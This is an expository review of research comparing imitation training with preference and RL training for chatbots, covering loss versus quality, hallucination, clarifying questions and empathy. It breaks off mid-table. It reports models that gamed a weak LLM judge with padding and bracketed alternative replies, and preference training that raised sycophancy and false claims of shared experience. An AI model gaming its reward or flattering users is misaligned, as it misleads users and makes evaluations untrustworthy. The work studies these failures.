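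The first comparison was between runs that used the same model, task and training method, and differed only in learning rate and number of examples per update. The runs with lower held-out loss usually had better grades. The rank correlation between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a run with lower loss always had a better grade.

Loss did not work for comparing model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models predicted the text of some tasks better than Qwen models of similar size but got lower grades.

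Held-out loss also failed as a guide to the number of epochs. With 5,000 examples, it was lowest after about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while grades held steady or improved up to the eighth epoch. But the extra training caused harm that did not show in these grades, which covered only the customer's task. One model followed 73% of a separate set of general instructions after two epochs and only 34% after eight.

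The older findings fit this pattern. Loss ranked Meena's versions well because they shared their data and decoding, but it was a poor guide to quality for LIMA and InstructGPT, which were trained repeatedly on the same examples. A model whose loss is lower because it has a bigger network or better settings has probably learned more about conversation, while one that stopped training earlier may only be less certain.

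The Baseten data makes loss look like a better measure of conversational quality than it would be in ordinary chat, because a model wrote the examples and revised each one until it passed the task's own evaluation. A model that learns to predict these examples is therefore learning to predict text that already scores well. Human conversations contain many replies that a judge would score poorly, and a model can also lower its loss by learning to predict those.

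### Predicting everyday dialogue

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) directly compared likelihood with a judge's score as training objectives for conversation. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters) had to produce the next line in dialogues from DailyDialog, a collection of short written dialogues about daily life, work and school.

The researchers trained four versions of the model, two with likelihood and two with RL using an LLM judge. One version in each pair reasoned before replying. Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each version with the real human replies, without knowing which was which, and either picked the more natural and appropriate one or declared a tie.

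| Training | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning, trained on likelihood | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| RL with a judge | −4.4 | 0% |
| RL with a judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as they appear to be, SFT lowered perplexity from about 35 to 5.6. SFT also brought the model's replies close to parity with people's, so prediction and ratings improved together. The judge-trained models became much worse at predicting people's replies and won no comparisons.

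Each win rate is based on 200 judgements, and the difference between SFT and the reasoning model is only five judgements, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement over the untrained model is more convincing. The study covers only one small model and one set of short dialogues between two speakers, so it provides little evidence about how a large chatbot would behave over a long conversation.

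#### Training the reasoning

DailyDialog doesn't record what people were thinking, so ordinary SFT on it cannot teach the model to reason. Gandhi and colleagues therefore let the model write its own reasoning and rewarded reasoning that made the real reply easier to predict.

Let x be the conversation, y the real human reply and z a piece of reasoning by the model. The model writes 16 pieces of reasoning for each conversation. The reward for each piece is log p(y | x, z), the log-probability that the model assigns to the real reply after that reasoning. Training raises the probability of the real reply after each piece of reasoning, as in SFT. It also uses RL to make a piece of reasoning more probable if its reward was above the group's average, and less probable if it was below.

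Suppose someone says that their cat ran away and that they still hope she will return. The real reply is "I hope she does." To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model writes only two pieces of reasoning and is equally likely to write either:

| Reasoning | Probability of the real reply | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are still hopeful, so share the hope | 0.04 | −3.22 | +1.39 |
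| Find out where the cat went | 0.0025 | −5.99 | −1.39 |

RL makes the first piece of reasoning more common. The reward depends only on whether the reasoning helped predict what the person said, so no judge has to decide whether it was sensible or kind.

The method relies on an inequality:

log p(y | x) = log [average of p(y | x, z)] ≥ average of log p(y | x, z)

In the example, the average probability of the human reply is 0.02125, and its logarithm is −3.85. The average reward is lower, at −4.61, consistent with the inequality. Raising the average reward therefore raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the human reply. Although the method uses RL, it has the same goal as SFT.

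#### The gamed judge

The judge in this study compared the model's reply with the real one, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the same information. It did not rate how good the reply was. Both objectives therefore rewarded the model for imitating a human reply, whether imitation was measured by probability or by a judge's opinion of the content.

During training, the judge's scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, while the replies became steadily less human. The models wrote long monologues, repeated details of the conversation, asked unnecessary questions and copied recent lines word for word. Some offered several possible replies in brackets, presumably because one of them might match. When Gandhi and colleagues added filters and a reward based on length, the models found other ways to raise their scores. Reasoning made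 the problem worse because it helped the models find replies that the judge would score highly.

The researchers had checked their measures beforehand. On 50 samples, Claude Opus 4.5's scores for meaning and completeness correlated with people's scores at more than 0.5. The scores from the judge they used, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had a similar correlation with Claude's. They had dropped measures of style and intention because even Claude's scores on those agreed poorly with people's. But moderate agreement on ordinary replies does not guarantee that a judge will recognise the strange replies a model can learn to produce when it is trained to raise the judge's scores.

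These results show the risk of using a weak judge, not that RL is unsuitable for conversation. The tricks worked less well on Claude, which the researchers could not afford to use for training. A stronger judge, or one that people had trained to spot padding, might have produced a better chatbot. These particular tricks do not work on the likelihood objective, because a reply with five alternatives in brackets does not make the real reply any more probable.

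### Human-like and helpful

Gandhi and colleagues set out to simulate people, and their annotators judged the replies by that standard. A chatbot's users often want something else. In one of the study's examples of success, the model tells the person whose cat has run away that it is sorry, then adds, "I've got a cat too. She's very cute." A person might well say this, but it is false when a chatbot says it, and it doesn't help the user find the cat.

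The chatbot Meena claimed experiences it could not have had. It told one user that it had heard a joke in the food court of a shopping mall, and the user replied, "wow, i didn't know you could walk!" Its training data consisted of people talking about their own lives, so the replies it learned to predict often implied that the speaker had a body, a home and a past. Lower perplexity on such data makes a chatbot better at producing these false claims.

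Some of the most useful replies are unlikely in ordinary human conversation. Few people could answer a tax question clearly and completely, and most friends would say they didn't know. Likelihood training on ordinary conversations would teach a chatbot to say the same. For InstructGPT, paid demonstrators instead wrote the kind of answer an assistant should give.

Asking annotators to pick the more natural reply can also penalise helpful behaviour. Clarifying questions were among the faults of the judge-trained models because they were out of place in casual dialogues, but a chatbot may need to ask a user with a missing parcel for the order number.

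### Are human replies good enough to copy?

When a model writes badly, almost any competent person's replies are worth copying, but this becomes less obvious as models improve. In Meena's tests, people's replies made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time, so a model that copied these people exactly would give a vague or senseless reply one time in four.

A direct comparison suggests that by 2024, raters found language models' replies more empathetic than those of some human writers. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Welivita and Pu had compiled from 2,000 situations in which somebody shares an experience. For each situation, the dataset contains a person's reply and replies from GPT-4, Llama 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral, all since replaced by newer models. People rated each reply's empathy as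 bad, okay or good. Most replies from every source were rated good, but the models generally did better than the people.

In one situation, a person's bag of tacos split open outside a restaurant. The human reply, which began "NOT THE TACOS!!!!" and described how frustrating it is to lose food you were craving, received the lowest rating. GPT-4 replied that it was sorry to hear about the tacos and understood why the person would be upset, and it received the highest. Many people would probably enjoy the human reply more if it came from a friend. The ratings may therefore reflect a preference for careful, explicit sympathy, which is easy to recognise in a single reply but can become tiresome when a chatbot offers it every day.

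Xie and colleagues used these ratings to reverse the usual roles of human and model replies in training. When a model's reply was rated good and the human reply bad or merely okay, they used DPO to train for the model's reply over the human one.

Highly rated replies may not make good training examples, and ratings alone cannot show whether they do. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same messages, one with human replies and one with machine replies, and compare the results. Xie and colleagues mixed the two kinds of reply in their SFT data. In 2023, LIMA, which was trained mostly on replies written by people, outperformed Alpaca, which was trained on machine-written ones. But the two datasets also differed in how carefully their makers had selected the examples, and the model that wrote Alpaca's examples was much weaker than today's models.

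Whether people or models write the training replies may matter less than whether those replies are improved before training. In the Baseten experiments, an evaluator gave feedback on what was wrong with a model's first draft, and the model tried again. The final examples were better than the model's usual replies. A person working with an editor could also produce better demonstrations, but this would cost more.

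### Whether the demonstrators set a ceiling

Gandhi and colleagues' best model won 49.75% of its comparisons with real replies, and much better prediction would not have taken it far beyond that. If a model predicted human replies perfectly and sampled its own replies from those predictions, its reply and the real one would be two draws from the same distribution. A judge who could not see their source would have no systematic reason to prefer either. With ties counted as half a win, the model would win 50% of the time on average, however good or bad the human replies were.

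Decoding can raise this ceiling. In the example of the dog that died, a perfect copy that always picks the most likely reply is always kind. Against a randomly chosen person, it wins 30% of the time and ties 70% of the time, for a win rate of 65% if ties count as half. It beats the average person it learned from because it leaves out the minority's mistakes. This works only if the most common reply is a good one. If the most common reply is a dull "Good, thanks", picking it makes the chatbot worse than most of the people in its data.

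The ceiling may explain why the studies conflict. Lower loss might improve conversation only until the model converses as well as the people it copies. Meena fits this explanation, since all its versions scored below humans and improved as perplexity fell. BlenderBot also fits, though less clearly. Its two largest models were already close to parity with human conversation, and the one with lower perplexity was no more engaging.

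Differences in certainty explain the fine-tuning results better than the demonstrators' skill does. Nothing suggests that InstructGPT's SFT models had overtaken the people who wrote their demonstrations after one epoch, yet from then on their ratings improved as their held-out loss rose. The agents in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* were copying a teacher model and still had more to learn from it when their loss began to rise. If the demonstrators' skill were the explanation, lower loss should have helped in both cases.

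*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) took versions of a base model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same conversations from Anthropic. The longer the pretraining, the better the fine-tuned model predicted held-out conversations from that set. But in chat tests, the later intermediate versions did about as well as the final one, with win rates near 50%. The models may have learned all that these conversations could teach about good replies. Or the improvement in prediction may have been specific to Anthropic's conversations, since the chat tests used other prompts and loss on a second set of conversations levelled off or got slightly worse. Testing the first explanation would require comparing the models with the writers of the original replies, which nobody did.

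In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested the related idea that the best training loss depends on how much the model already knows. They compared the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token. When p is 0.01, the usual loss pushes that token's score up by 0.99, and the alternative by only 0.0099. The alternative therefore trains the model very little on tokens it gives a low probability, much as dynamic fine-tuning does.

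These are the results for one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on three kinds of task. The second column shows roughly how much probability base models gave to the tokens of the demonstrations before fine-tuning:

| Task | Typical probability before SFT | Score with −log p | Score with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 6.49% | 10.56% |
| Medical questions | 0.50 | 47.23% | 45.89% |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles | 0.01 | 1.34% | 0% |

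Likelihood worked better than the alternative objective on unfamiliar material but worse on material the model already knew well. In mathematics, the alternative also gave the training examples a higher average probability. Whether it predicted them better depends on whether one averages the probabilities or their logarithms, because a few tokens with probabilities near zero can dominate an average of logarithms.

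Li, Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern with general instructions, the closest of their tests to ordinary chatbot use. They trained Qwen2.5 models of increasing size on the same examples. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, gave better replies after ordinary likelihood training, while the largest, with 14 billion, did better with the alternative. A strong model can therefore benefit from learning less from the words to which it assigns the lowest probability. But they measure strength by how well a model predicts the demonstrations, not how well it converses, and a model can be very good at predicting mediocre replies.

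## Can imitation teach helpfulness?

Paid demonstrators can write better replies for a model to copy than those found in ordinary conversation. Developers still need to know whether copying is enough, or whether a model becomes more helpful when people also judge its replies.

### InstructGPT

The best-known early comparison is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 labellers. For SFT, they used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labellers also ranked four to nine model replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to run RL on the SFT model.

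Labellers liked plain GPT-3's replies least. They liked the replies better when the model was given a prompt with examples, better still after SFT, and most after RL. InstructGPT, the final model, won 73.4% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The choice of demonstrations mattered about as much as adding RL. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 model won 26.8%. The public collections were largely tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the model to write something or suggest ideas.

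The comparison between SFT and RL was unequal. Ranking four replies yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so RL training used at least 200,000 human comparisons that SFT did not. Nobody knows how the SFT model would have done if the labellers had spent that time writing more demonstrations. But the SFT baseline also benefited somewhat from human judgement, because OpenAI picked the version that the reward model scored highest.

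### Scores after each stage

Developers of open models now publish scores for each stage of training. The table shows results on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. The figures come from *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the models that Karouzos and colleagues tested for variety.

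| Model | After SFT | After the second stage | After the third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 20.0 | 20.6 (RL) | 32.7 (DPO) |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 22.6 | 25.9 (RL) | 59.4 (DPO) |
| Olmo Instruct, 32 billion parameters | 42.2 | 69.7 (DPO) | 59.8 (RL) |

In all three models, DPO produced the large gain in chat scores. RL barely improved Apertus's chat scores, though it improved the model's reasoning and ability to follow precise instructions. It lowered Olmo's chat score by ten points while raising its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 23.3% to 57.9%. Rewarding a model therefore improves its conversation only if the reward concerns conversation.

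Some of DPO's gain may come from length, since judges tend to favour longer replies. The larger Apertus model's replies averaged 367 tokens after SFT, 253 after RL and 495 after DPO. But length can't explain all of the gain, because Olmo's scores are adjusted for it, and in *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) the SFT model scored lower despite writing longer replies. That study gave one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model further SFT and another copy DPO. After an adjustment for length, the SFT copy won 81.5% of comparisons with an OpenAI model from 2022, and the DPO copy won 92.4%. The starting model had already had instruction training, so the study tests ways to improve a working chatbot rather than ways to make one.

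SFT can also introduce faults. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that SFT alone left an Arabic-centred model prone to repetition loops, and that the developers added a preference stage specifically to remove them.

#### The same replies, copied or compared

Scores after each stage leave open whether any further training would have helped. The Olmo team ran a more careful test. A large Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote one reply to each prompt, and a tiny one with 0.6 billion wrote another. Starting from the same SFT model, the team either continued SFT on the large model's replies or used DPO to prefer them to the tiny model's. These are scores in per cent, where the average covers ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following:

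| Training | Average | 2025 AIME | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the better replies | 64.5 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
| DPO on both replies | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.2 |

Training the model to copy the better replies made it worse on every test. The team suspects that these replies were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. Yet the same replies became useful once the model could compare them with worse ones. Copying pulls a model towards the writer's level, whereas a comparison shows how a good answer differs from a bad one, and even a model that is already better than both writers can still move in that direction.

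The team assumed that the larger model's reply in each pair would be better, rather than asking people to judge. So preference training can help without expensive human ratings, at least in the subjects tested here, which did not include open-ended conversation.

### Copying ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many groups tried to reproduce it cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its replies. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how well this worked. They collected conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online and fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens.

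The first results surprised them. Crowdworkers who compared replies without knowing their source rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But ratings levelled off quickly as the researchers added data, and tests with right answers told a different story. This is how the 13-billion-parameter model did on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects covered by Wikipedia:

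| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| ChatGPT's replies in general conversations | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27% |
| ChatGPT itself | 31% |

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained copy and 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT itself. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. When asked how one RL method improved on another, the copy gave an overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

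Style is easier to copy than factual knowledge because every example teaches it. If 80,000 of 100,000 replies contain a list, the model sees 80,000 examples of when to write one, and the base model could already write lists. A fact about a minor painter may appear in one reply or none, and learning it doesn't help the model answer a question about a different painter. Gudibande and colleagues point out that imitation data may amount to a thousandth of a model's pretraining data. In their experiments, starting from a larger base model improved accuracy more than adding examples did.

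The score could have fallen from 20% to 15% even if the model forgot no facts, because Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference, which penalizes conversational answers. The better result in the third row took only 6,000 examples, too few to contain many of the test's answers, so the model probably learned mostly to state briefly what it already knew. Gudibande and colleagues similarly view fine-tuning in general as a way to teach a model to extract its own knowledge.

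In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) also found that SFT can improve conversation. They fine-tuned Pythia models of five sizes on 10,000 conversations from each of three datasets. An automatic judge scored how well replies kept to the context, on a scale of 1 to 5. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, rose from 1.30 to 4.33, while the smallest, with 160 million, reached only 1.45. Average scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly. The judge's scores for different qualities rose and fell together, so the context scores may reflect only a general impression of the replies.

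Raters who miss confidently stated errors are a problem for RL as well as SFT. A reward model learns from ratings like those of the crowdworkers, so if they gave high scores to well-organised false answers, the model will too.

### Facts the writer knows and the model does not

Imitation may also teach a model to make things up. Suppose someone asks when a village bakery opened, and the demonstrator, who lives nearby, writes "1987". The model's pretraining data contained nothing about this bakery. Before fine-tuning, the model names a year half the time and otherwise answers "I don't know". When it names a year, each of 50 years has the same probability, 0.02.

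The model therefore gives "1987" a probability of 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, and the loss is 4.61. If it stops saying it doesn't know and always names a year, the probability doubles to 0.02 and the loss falls to 3.91. Likelihood training thus favors always naming a year, even though this raises the share of wrong answers to such questions from 49% to 98%.

The model could lower the loss further by memorising the date, but that would only help with this bakery. Learning to name a year lowers the loss on every question of this kind, including questions about bakeries that appear in no demonstration. Gudibande and colleagues credit this argument to John Schulman, of the InstructGPT team, and others, and suggest that developers may therefore want to avoid demonstrations from a more knowledgeable model. That advice conflicts with common practice in 2026, when stronger models write much of the data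 for SFT.

A reward can discourage guessing. Under the K2 Team's scoring rule, always naming a year would earn 0.02 points on average, while declining to answer would earn 0.25. This works only if the judge knows the right answer and the rule gives declining a higher average score than guessing.

Defenders of SFT can reply that the fault lies in the demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, developers can put each question to the base model several times and check the answers. They keep the factual demonstration if the model is usually right, and otherwise replace it with an admission of ignorance. The bakery demonstration would become "I don't know when it opened", and the same loss would then train the model to admit ignorance instead of guessing.

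This reply is sound, but it makes demonstrations less convenient. A dataset matched to what one model knows would teach a larger model to deny knowing things it knows and a smaller one to guess. Developers also need correct answers to check the model's attempts against. They are then judging the model's own output, much as they would for RL, and using SFT to train the model on those judgments.

Training on judgements also doesn't reliably stop a model from making things up. In tasks such as summarising, where the reply should use only what the prompt contains, InstructGPT invented details in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when somebody asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe it helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few training prompts contained a false premise. InstructGPT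 also sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and they suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident false answers across the training stages of Tülu 3, an open series that starts with a Llama base model and applies SFT, then DPO, then RL with checkable rewards. The model's confidence in the first word of its answers rose at every stage, and both DPO and RL amplified its confident errors. DPO can teach caution only if the judge sometimes prefers a cautious reply.

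### Asking before answering

A helpful reply sometimes has to be a question. If a user writes "Write a speech for my sister's big day", the assistant can't tell whether the sister is getting married or graduating. In datasets of single replies, each demonstration goes straight from a message to a finished answer, so the model learns to give a finished answer even when the message leaves out information it needs.

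OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT made this more likely. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to try to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which were the prompts where a clarifying question would have been most useful. But the final evaluation instructions counted asking for clarification as helpful if a prompt was too confusing.

The demonstrator may know something about the user that the model does not. In a recorded helpdesk chat, a staff member can see the customer's order on another screen, so they don't need to ask for its number. A model trained on the transcript is given only the customer's message and a reply that mentions order 48213. It can lower its loss by stating a number, when it should ask the customer for one.

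RL on single replies has a similar blind spot. InstructGPT's RL stage presented a prompt, scored one reply and ended there, so a question could never earn credit for the better answer it would have led to. Suppose that 60% of people who send the message about the sister mean a wedding. The right speech earns 1 point, the wrong one earns 0, and each extra turn costs 0.1 because it takes up the user's time. The table compares the two strategies:

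| First reply | Score if judged alone | Average score for the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Write a wedding speech | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Is she getting married?" | 0 | 0.9 |

Guessing gets a higher single-reply score than asking, but asking gets a higher score for the whole conversation as long as a guess would be right less than 90% of the time. If the user has already mentioned the groom, the question wastes a turn and lowers the conversation's score.

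SFT can teach a model to ask questions if the demonstrations are whole conversations in which the assistant asks them. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data greatly improved its handling of later turns. But a transcript records only what happened after the reply the assistant chose, so the model gets no training signal about whether a different reply would have saved the user trouble.

Training on complete conversations supplies that information, usually with a simulated user in place of a person. This training helped the mathematics tutor that Wang and colleagues trained, but their document-editing assistant got worse until they improved the simulated user.

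It therefore matters a lot how closely a simulated user resembles a real one. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in the same order as the people did, but they identified an individual's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings matched their first choice 68.8% of the time. Simulated users of this kind can help developers choose between models, but they are a poor guide to what one person wants, which is what a clarifying question is supposed to find out.

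### What people reward

The main experiment in *PRISM-X* measured how training a model on people's preferences improves it and what else the training changes. The participants came from a group of 1,500 people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues used the group's ratings to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. They also trained a version that adapted to each person's own ratings. Participants then held conversations of about five turns with both versions, the original Llama model, and a Llama model whose prompt described the participant, without knowing which was which.

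On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the model trained on everyone's preferences 4.33 points above the original and the personalised one 5.78 points above it. They rated the model with the descriptive prompt 3.61 points below the original. The advantage held even in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the original ratings had not covered.

Training also made the replies longer. The first reply averaged 306 characters for the original model and 355 for the two trained models, and the odds that a participant would choose a reply rose 57% with every extra 100 characters. Adjusting for length removed much of the advantage of training on everyone's preferences, but the personalised version kept a significant lead.

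Another language model scored the conversations for several traits on a scale of 1 to 10. One of them was relationship-seeking, which means acting as the user's friend, for instance by claiming shared experiences. The last column shows how many more points participants gave a conversation for each extra point of the trait, after an adjustment for length:

| Trait | Change after preference training | Rating points per point of the trait |
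|---|---|---|
| Specific content | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of each change's contribution: 2.2 points for specific content, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so they can't establish why people preferred a reply. They suggest that over half of the gain from these traits came from useful content, and the rest from flattery and a show of friendship, which people liked in a short conversation but might not benefit from over months.

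SFT might also have produced this, because a model can learn flattery from flattering demonstrations. *PRISM-X* cannot show whether it would have, because Meta had already trained the original Llama model on preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the stages separately. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled between SFT and DPO, and it stayed high after RL.

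The increase in sycophancy depended on where the pairs came from. Training only on pairs ranked by a GPT judge led to less sycophancy than training only on pairs that set a large model's reply against a tiny model's. The method that outperformed further SFT on reasoning also made the model more inclined to agree with its users. Developers who rely on it need a separate test for sycophancy, because the scores it improves don't measure that.

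### Engagement on Chai

Companies can also judge replies by what users do next. Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play fictional characters, friends and mentors. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to choose replies. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. The team had found that fine-tuning on standard collections of dialogue made it bland.

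A small reward model learned to predict from past chats whether the user would write back. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. In randomized tests, conversations were up to 70% longer with the new system than with the old one. In separate tests with groups of at least 10,000 new users, the share who kept coming back rose by more than 30%.

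Only the choice of reply had changed. The likelihood-trained chatbot could already write the more engaging replies, just as the network that Li, Galley and colleagues trained in 2015 could already write specific ones. Longer conversations are a reasonable goal for an app that sells entertainment, and they are much easier to measure than satisfaction.

Chai's engagement labels are a bad measure of help. In their simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message and as not engaging if they stopped. If someone asks how to reset a router, gets the right answer and goes back to work, that answer is labeled not engaging. The reward model would learn to score it below an answer that failed to fix the router and led the user to send another message.

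## Can imitation teach empathy?

Suppose two people each write to the same friend, "Mum moves into the care home on Friday." One feels relieved and is ashamed of it, and the other dreads coming home to an empty house. The friend knows them both and sends each a different reply. A transcript would contain the friend's words, but not what the friend knew about either person or how each felt after reading the reply.

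SFT uses only the text of the exchanges, so a model trained on both would give each reply about half the time, whichever kind of person was writing.

A chatbot can learn to copy sympathetic wording as easily as any other style. Understanding what the user feels and acting on it are harder to learn, because they depend on information that the transcript may leave out. Researchers have tried to supply this information either by describing the user's state in the demonstrations or by rewarding replies for their effect on a user, who is almost always simulated.

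### Collected dialogues

Researchers initially collected sympathetic conversations and fine-tuned chatbots on them. The best-known collection was EmpatheticDialogues (Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), in which one person describes a situation from their life and another replies. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *RLVER* that the early collections often contained only single exchanges and covered few situations. ESConv, released in 2021, had longer conversations and labels for the supporter's strategy.

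Chatbots trained this way look weak in recent tests. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people in distress and scored how well those people were doing by the end of the conversation. Four chatbots fine-tuned for emotional support averaged between 29 and 40, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model with no special training in empathy, scored 59. The four have different base models, so the result does not show that counselling data made them worse. A fair test would have to apply every training method to the same starting model.

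### Fifty therapy transcripts

Tahir (2025) ran such a test in *The Thinking Therapist*, using acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which helps people change how they relate to painful thoughts instead of getting rid of them. The language model Mistral-Large wrote 100 transcripts of 25 turns each, playing both therapist and patient. A second model sent weak replies back for revision. Tahir then rated every transcript by hand and kept the best 50, which gave 1,250 examples.

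The starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters and could already chat. Tahir trained some copies with SFT and others with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which keeps the SFT loss and adds a comparison with a worse reply:

loss = SFT loss on the better reply + λ · log(1 + odds of the worse reply / odds of the better reply)

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the average probability of the reply's tokens, and λ weights the comparison. If p is 0.5 for the better reply and 0.4 for the worse one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the logarithm is 0.51. Lowering the worse reply's p to 0.2 reduces the logarithm to 0.22.

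GPT-5-mini then simulated 150 new patients, and every version of the model held one session with each. Half the versions wrote out their reasoning before each reply. A Mistral-Large model fine-tuned on human ratings scored the sessions on two clinical scales, one for the therapist's empathy and one for fidelity, or how closely the therapist followed ACT.

| Training | Empathy | Empathy, with reasoning | Fidelity | Fidelity, with reasoning |
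|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.45 | 5.29 | 26.26 | 26.87 |
| SFT | 4.72 | 5.07 | 22.12 | 24.79 |
| ORPO | 5.76 | 5.68 | 29.48 | 29.56 |

As a therapist, the model scored lower on empathy and fidelity after SFT and higher on both after ORPO. Written reasoning helped only the SFT model, raising its empathy score by 0.35 points and its fidelity score by 2.68. Tahir suggests that a model trained only by imitation needs reasoning as a scaffold. A simpler explanation may be that the reasoning in the demonstrations included the therapist's view of the patient, which transcripts normally omit. Even with written reasoning, the SFT model scored below the model without fine-tuning.

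Tahir argues that SFT copied what the therapist said, while ORPO learned how a therapist listens and paces a session. The small dataset may matter as much, because SFT probably overfitted on 1,250 examples, and Tahir expects more varied data to help SFT more than ORPO. Tahir does not say where the worse replies came from, so it is hard to know what ORPO learned to avoid.

Another weakness is that the judge came from the same model that wrote the transcripts, so it might favour writing like its own. But both trained versions had learned from that writing, so this bias does not explain why SFT came last. The judge's empathy scores also correlated at 0.84 to 0.87 with its scores on three parts of the fidelity scale, so the two scales may reflect one general impression.

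### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Tahir had also considered RL with LLM judges, but dropped it after repeated training failures. Wang, Ma and colleagues, at Tencent, got a version of it to work. Their method, RLVER, needs no demonstrations of empathy, because the reward comes from a simulated user's mood. Training repeats this loop:

1. The simulator, a language model, receives a character with a personality, a recent event, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting praise.
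2. The simulated user opens the conversation and the chatbot replies.
3. The simulator writes down the user's inner thoughts about the reply and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
4. It writes the user's next message to suit the new mood, and the chatbot replies again.
5. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns.
6. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation. RL then makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more probable.

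Suppose the user has missed a promotion and wants somebody to recognise two years of hard work. If the chatbot suggests asking the manager for feedback, the score might fall from 50 to 42. If it instead says how unfair missing the promotion must feel after two years, the score might rise to 60.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios. On a benchmark with the same kind of simulated user, its score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that failed, with a final score below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. This version reasoned before each reply. A version trained without reasoning reached only 61.7. Performance in other subjects declined little. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, for instance, went from 77.8% to 76.6%.

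The result is weaker evidence about empathy than it appears from the numbers. DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulator in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. The researchers call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score from written reasoning, but unlike in mathematics, there is no independent fact to check that reasoning against. Their main comparison also has no SFT model, so it cannot show that RL teaches empathy better than imitation does.

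Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, tested an RLVER model with three other judges. They used RLVER's own benchmark and EQ-Bench 3, which uses role-play and the analysis of transcripts:

| Judge | RLVER's benchmark, before training | After RLVER | EQ-Bench 3, before training | After RLVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
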